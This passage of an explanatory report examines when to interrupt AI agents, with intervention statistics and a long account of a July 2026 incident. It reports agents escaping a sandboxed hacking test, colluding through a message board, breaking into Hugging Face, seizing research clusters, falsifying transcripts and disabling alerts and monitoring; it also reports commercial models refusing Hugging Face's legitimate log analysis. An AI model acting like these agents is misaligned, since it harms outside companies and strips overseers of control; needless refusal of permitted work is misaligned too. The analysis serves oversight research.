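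All the damage came from interruptions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. For example, Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, the agent started searching, the search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer to 3.3% of HotPotQA questions on its own and to 46.1% with the critic. A longer, more specific warning made MiniMax perform even worse.

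Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, offer another reason why accurate alarms rescue so few runs. They studied coding agents on 500 real software issues. A score based only on how many other models had failed an issue, not on the run itself, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors that read the agent's work reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once issue difficulty and the model's general ability were accounted for. A predictor can therefore score well mostly by detecting hard tasks, and retrying a task that is beyond the agent rarely helps. The critic's 0.94 may also partly reflect task difficulty, because its training labels also came from whole runs.

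Retrying can work in other cases. In a separate data set with older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same issue. An alarm that identified the unlucky runs would be valuable, but Shi and Assunção found that current predictors can hardly do so. Predictors can still reduce computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that cut it by 14.6% to 20.4% by abandoning and restarting unpromising runs, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

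### Interventions that rescue more than they break

Vasudev and colleagues argue that r and d depend mainly on the agent, but other experiments suggest that the intervention matters at least as much. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, HiSentinel, to check each action of a coding agent before it runs. HiSentinel allows the action, sends it back with a specific correction, or pauses the agent to ask a person. They trained it on records of past runs, including what happened after each action, so that it would learn which mistakes were worth stopping.

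On 50 software tasks, the agent alone solved 15. With HiSentinel it solved 22, including eight it had failed alone, but it failed one it had solved alone. A rival system that gave feedback every five steps led the agent to solve one task it had failed alone and to fail six it had solved.

| Intervention, same agent | r | d | Agent must fail more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 8 of 35 (23%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 23% |
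| Feedback every five steps | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 93% |

The agent failed 70% of the time, so the condition favours HiSentinel and rules out its rival. But the counts are small. When the team reused stored calculations to save computing time, the number solved fell from 22 to 18, although this changed few of the model's decisions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, HiSentinel raised success on these tasks from 60% to 66%.

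Two weaker versions of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more necessary interventions, and solved only 17 and 18 tasks. An agent can often recognise a false alarm and carry on, but a missed mistake goes ahead.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. The system saves the agent's files and working record at each step. After a checker rejects its work, the agent can return to any saved point with a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% without rewinding to 87.8%. Restoring the files but not the record gave only 65.9%. Restoring the record but not the files (43.9%) and going back without the note (51.2%) were both worse than not rewinding. Because a rewind follows a definite rejection, it is less likely to disrupt work that was going well than an intervention based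 on a critic's guess.

### The window inside a run

Waiting to see whether an agent corrects itself is often sensible. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. If an operator interrupted at every error, about half the interruptions would therefore be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor of which errors would last, but did not test whether intervening based on its predictions helped.

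Some errors leave no time to wait before intervening. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half had made the decisive error by step 7 and were past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16. In 39% of the failures, the decisive error left no step in which to recover. A monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 82% of the time when it classified a run as lost, but it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. These agents used models from 2025, and stronger models may leave more time to intervene.

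Rollback can allow more time to intervene, but only for effects inside the agent's own workspace. AgentRewind cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat an action because they don't know whether it went through, and cites a security study in which restoring a saved state led to double payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and reversal of payments and deletions rarer still. Actions that rollback cannot undo have to be checked before the agent takes them.

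### When to ask a person

Having a person watch every step doesn't save much time. In an experiment in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people spent only 23.9 seconds per standard web task helping an agent, while the agent worked for 93.1 seconds, but they had to watch throughout and were unsure whether it had saved them any time. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), the agent calls an expert only after more than three failures in a row, a limit that balanced success on hard tasks against the burden on the expert.

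People also disagree about when to step in. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and the same record of 56 actions by a coding agent. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. The record covers a single run, but the disagreement is a reason to judge interventions by which runs they rescue and which they break, rather than by whether they match one expert's opinion.

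Permission requests for single actions get little attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Most individual requests are presumably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. More worryingly, the developer site Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Human review of agents therefore seems more useful for a few plans than for hundreds of commands.

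### From failed tasks to dangerous actions

In nearly all of these experiments, the worst outcome is an unfinished task. A broken run and an unrescued one cost the same, so the condition needs only p, r and d. When an agent might delete a company's records, the two costs differ. Let H be the harm of the dangerous action and L the loss from spoiling a harmless run. Intervention then pays if

p > d·L / (d·L + r·H)

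where p is now the share of runs that would do the harm, and r the share of those that the intervention stops. With r and d both at 100%, this is the cost-ratio rule. With Qwen's rates on HotPotQA and a harm 100 times as bad as a spoiled run, the bar falls from 53% to about 1%. An intervention that is a bad idea for ordinary mistakes can therefore be a good one for dangerous actions.

The benchmark values of r probably don't carry over to pausing an agent before a dangerous action. Putting an agent back on course is difficult, but a pause only has to stop the action, so r could be close to 100%. None of these experiments tested how an agent with a harmful aim responds to a correction. Skill at spotting mistakes may also not carry over to spotting unsafe behaviour. On a separate test of telling safe from unsafe agent behaviour, HiSentinel's balanced accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50%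 for guessing.

The damage to harmless work is easier to measure and can be severe. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a safety model that reviewed every action and blocked those it judged unsafe. On ordinary engineering tasks, it cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 34.1%, which means it spoiled at least 45% of the runs that would have succeeded. The success rate of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did not fall. Even if the reviewer stopped every dangerous run, and each of those would have been 100 times as bad as a spoiled run, using it with GPT-5.4 would be worthwhile only if more than about 1 run in 220 was dangerous.

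Anthropic's classifier interrupts much less often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that it wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in real use and misses 17% of the agent's overeager actions. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then in every 100,000 actions it would stop 83 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 others. That is worthwhile if preventing one harm matters more than avoiding five needless blocks. These rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a stress test with ambiguous instructions, the classifier missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the agent's permission.

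### Testing the intervention first

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. The operator runs the same tasks with and without the intervention, then calculates r, the share of failing runs it rescues, and d, the share of successful runs it breaks. The operator turns the intervention on only if the agent's failure rate without it is safely above d/(d+r). For dangerous actions, the pilot also needs staged cases in an isolated environment, because ordinary tasks show which runs the intervention breaks but not which dangerous actions it would stop.

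A pilot of 50 tasks is large enough to detect a severe loss in performance. MiniMax's 26-point loss on HotPotQA would show up as about 13 tasks, but Qwen's loss of 2 or 3 points would be indistinguishable from noise. The pilot's percentages for ALFWorld are consistent with 150 runs, in which the agent succeeded alone 16 times and the critic spoiled nine of those successes. With only 16 successes, the true value of d, the share the critic spoils, could plausibly lie anywhere between 33% and 77%, which puts the required failure rate between 73% and 87%. If no run breaks in 50 harmless tasks, d could still be as high as 6%.

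The results also apply only to the agent and the kind of task in the pilot. Vasudev and colleagues have not tested whether rates on one kind of task predict those on another, and they think it unlikely. Allowing interruptions only after the fifth step limited the damage on HotPotQA, but on ALFWorld the same rule cut Qwen's success with rollback to 4.3%, below the 5.8% it achieved alone. An operator who changes the agent's model or gives it new work has to repeat the test, and is unlikely to have time in an emergency to run every task twice.

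## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open access to the internet. Other agents later took control of some of OpenAI's own research computers. In most of the last section's experiments, a bad decision about interrupting an agent led at worst to a failed task. Here the agents were inside another company's live systems, and OpenAI's monitoring had first raised an alarm two weeks before they got in.

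On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts, the shorter *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that lists events to the minute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of their work. It concentrates on 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's response, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mostly from the company.

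The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks are impossible. According to METR, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

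### From the first warning to the shutdown

All times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team noticed at about this time, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared service | Received an alarm and investigated, but let the evaluation continue |
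| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Received a second alarm, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal information from Hugging Face | No known response at OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Made their last recorded move at Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut off network access |
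| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual requests on OpenAI's own systems | Received a third alarm |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Had gained control of a research cluster | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in and blocked the evaluation entirely |

The earliest abnormal act in OpenAI's record came before these, on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to the shared service that supplied agents with software packages. That alone was too minor to justify stopping a training run. Unauthorised internet access on 26 May was a much clearer sign of trouble, but OpenAI did not begin the final shutdown until 54 days later.

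The response to the 27 June alarm is the hardest to explain. Responders traced unusual network activity to the evaluation and found that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In its accounts, OpenAI does not explain this advice or identify who had the authority to reject it.

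The second alarm did lead OpenAI to interrupt the evaluations. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. Staff had treated the repair as the condition for restarting, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or what it meant. A better rule would have required OpenAI to find out why the agents had taken over the service before restarting.

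All three alarms came at weekends, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. With so few alarms this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask who is on call at weekends and what they may do without asking a manager.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to the company's own AI system for sorting security signals, which flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the company's later and longer report, adds that several layers of its security had produced signals, but nobody had raised the severity of the alerts as they should have. Both accounts can be true if the AI system connected the signals late. Neither gives the time of the first alarm, so the delay can't be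 divided between detection and response.

About 57 and a half hours passed between the first confirmed leak and the agents' last recorded move. About 44% of the attack's roughly 17,600 actions took place on the Saturday. OpenAI found that the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A team that waited until Monday morning to look at a Saturday alert would have missed nearly all of the attack. Hugging Face says a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

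When Hugging Face began to investigate, its staff wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The refusals were false positives by a safety filter, and they came when staff had the least time to appeal.

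Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the attack slowed. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended at the same point early on 12 July, although they had started at different times, but it could not learn why. OpenAI's list of events doesn't mention a shutdown that day. If the runs simply reached a preset limit, the largest reduction in the attack before Hugging Face responded was accidental.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and said that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, after they had triggered the third alarm.

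### The records and who read them

The agents' messages and written reasoning contained evidence of the break-in and were in OpenAI's systems throughout, but nobody was reading them as they arrived. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It had not used this monitoring on these evaluations.

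OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring during the investigation specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of misconduct.

Accounts also differ somewhat on how far to trust the records. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate record. Even a small share of false entries is a serious problem for an operator who has half an hour to decide whether an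 alarm is real, because a misleading passage could make the run look harmless.

### What a stop threshold could have been

Suppose an alarm goes off and staff need t hours to find out whether it is real. They can leave the evaluation running while they check, or pause it. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real and h the harm that a runaway evaluation does per hour. Let c be the cost of each hour that a harmless evaluation stands idle, and K the one-off cost of interrupting it, such as work that staff have to repeat. Leaving it running costs p·h·t on average, and pausing costs (1−p)·(c·t + K). Pausing is better when

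p > (c·t + K) / (c·t + K + h·t)

This is the first section's rule for provisional action, with K added for the damage the interruption itself causes. K is close to zero for a five-second pause in futures trading, but restarting an evaluation with thousands of agents may be expensive.

The figures here are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published these costs. Suppose an idle evaluation costs $20,000 an hour, interrupting an evaluation costs $30,000, and a runaway one does $1 million of harm an hour.

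| Time needed to check the alarm | Pause at once if the chance that it is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 28% |
| 30 minutes | 7% |
| 2 hours | 3% |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (the delay on 19 July) | 2.5% |

The threshold falls as the check gets longer because the operator incurs K only once, while the harm keeps growing. Letting the run continue is usually reasonable if the check will take five minutes, but if it will take all afternoon, the operator should pause even when the alarm is almost certainly false.

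The threshold is sensitive to h, the harm per hour. If a runaway evaluation did only $100,000 of harm an hour, staff facing a 30-minute check should pause only above 44%. People who assumed the agents could not get out of the research network might have had a figure like that in mind on 27 June. But no threshold in the table explains that day's decision, because responders had already confirmed the activity was real. They must have thought the harm was very small, or that this was normal behaviour in a hacking test.

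The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly, which it did not on 19 July. The most serious event OpenAI lists after the 12:03 alarm came at 14:43, when agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Agents took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alarm, would have come before all of this. Delay was harmful partly because it gave the agents a chance to interfere with the means of stopping them.

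A pause would have worked only if it had stopped every run. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 on 19 July and had blocked new launches by the next day. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### Alarms for a test that is supposed to look dangerous

It is hard to set a threshold for a hacking test because the agents' normal work looks like an attack. Suppose that 1 evaluation in 1,000 gets out of control, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For every 10,000 evaluations, it raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so an alarm has an 8% chance of being real. With the illustrative costs and a 30-minute check, pausing is barely worthwhile, because needless pauses cost about $4 million and justified ones prevent $4.5 million of harm.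 If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 47%, and the case for pausing would be much stronger.

One option is to raise the alarm when an agent crosses a boundary, rather than when its activity looks suspicious. Probing software may be part of an agent's task, but reaching the internet from an evaluation without internet access almost never is. OpenAI is now writing such triggers, including ones for attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of other organisations' security.

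A boundary alarm is of little use in a test that allows internet access. If an agent in such a test submitted harmful code to a real software project, contacting the project would cross no network boundary, so a person or program would have to monitor what the agent was doing there to detect the problem. The project's maintainers might notice first, but as outsiders they could not stop the test.

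### New rules for stopping a run

In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since changed that default. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

For the most severe alerts, 30 minutes may still be too long. Under the illustrative figures, if an alert has an even chance of being real, waiting half an hour costs $250,000 and pausing first costs $20,000. Waiting makes sense only for alerts that are very probably false. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, and it is also working on a way to end an evaluation if the people paged do not answer. In August it was still developing the tools to find and halt every evaluation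 of a given type across the company.

The rule will probably produce many pauses. Hugging Face needed hours to analyse its records even with AI, so responders will often be unable to prove within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Having the agents' full records and fast search tools would help. With only the monitor's summary, responders could do little more than confirm its verdict, as the Patriot crews did. Neither of OpenAI's August accounts gives the monitor's false alarm rate, which outsiders would need to judge whether the rule is practical or whether staff will soon start dismissing alerts without investigating them.

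OpenAI also limited what its researchers could do. It restricted internet access and access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models involved, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI writes that this work has come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It has not put a figure on either, so outsiders cannot compare them with the harm.

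Another objection is that safeguards can spoil the test. OpenAI had switched off its usual protections to measure the most its models could do. With the protections that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold. This is a fair argument against using those protections in every evaluation, but it does not apply to a monitor that reads the agents' records and intervenes only if it finds something serious.

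A stop rule that waits for an alarm also fails if the agents can silence it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), California notes in its November lawsuit that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. One response is to stop a run automatically when its monitor stops reporting, though this would interrupt runs needlessly whenever the monitor broke down for ordinary reasons.

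### What outsiders learn, and when

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's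 published reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the figure of 80 is right, the lower count of 27 matters for intervention thresholds as well as for honesty. Other developers and regulators who relied on it would estimate that agents get out of control about a third as often as they really do, and would then demand too much evidence before stopping a run.

Reporting laws are meant to give authorities better information. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53 as the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows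 72 hours.

Even the shortest of these limits is longer than the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a report will rarely stop an attack in progress. It can bring in outside help, warn other possible targets and let people learn from the case. Learning takes much longer than 72 hours. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, but thinks that narrower early ones could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's own report on OpenAI came out 38 days after the alarm of 19 July.

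The break-in might not have counted under SB 53. As enacted, the law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met those conditions.

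OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, two days after the third alarm, so a faster deadline counted from that alarm would have changed little. A 72-hour limit counted from the first alarm on 27 June would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. Agents had also used accounts on Hugging Face's platform without permission on 26 May, so an even earlier warning was possible. OpenAI has found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack, but Hugging Face could have used the warning to watch for such automated visitors.
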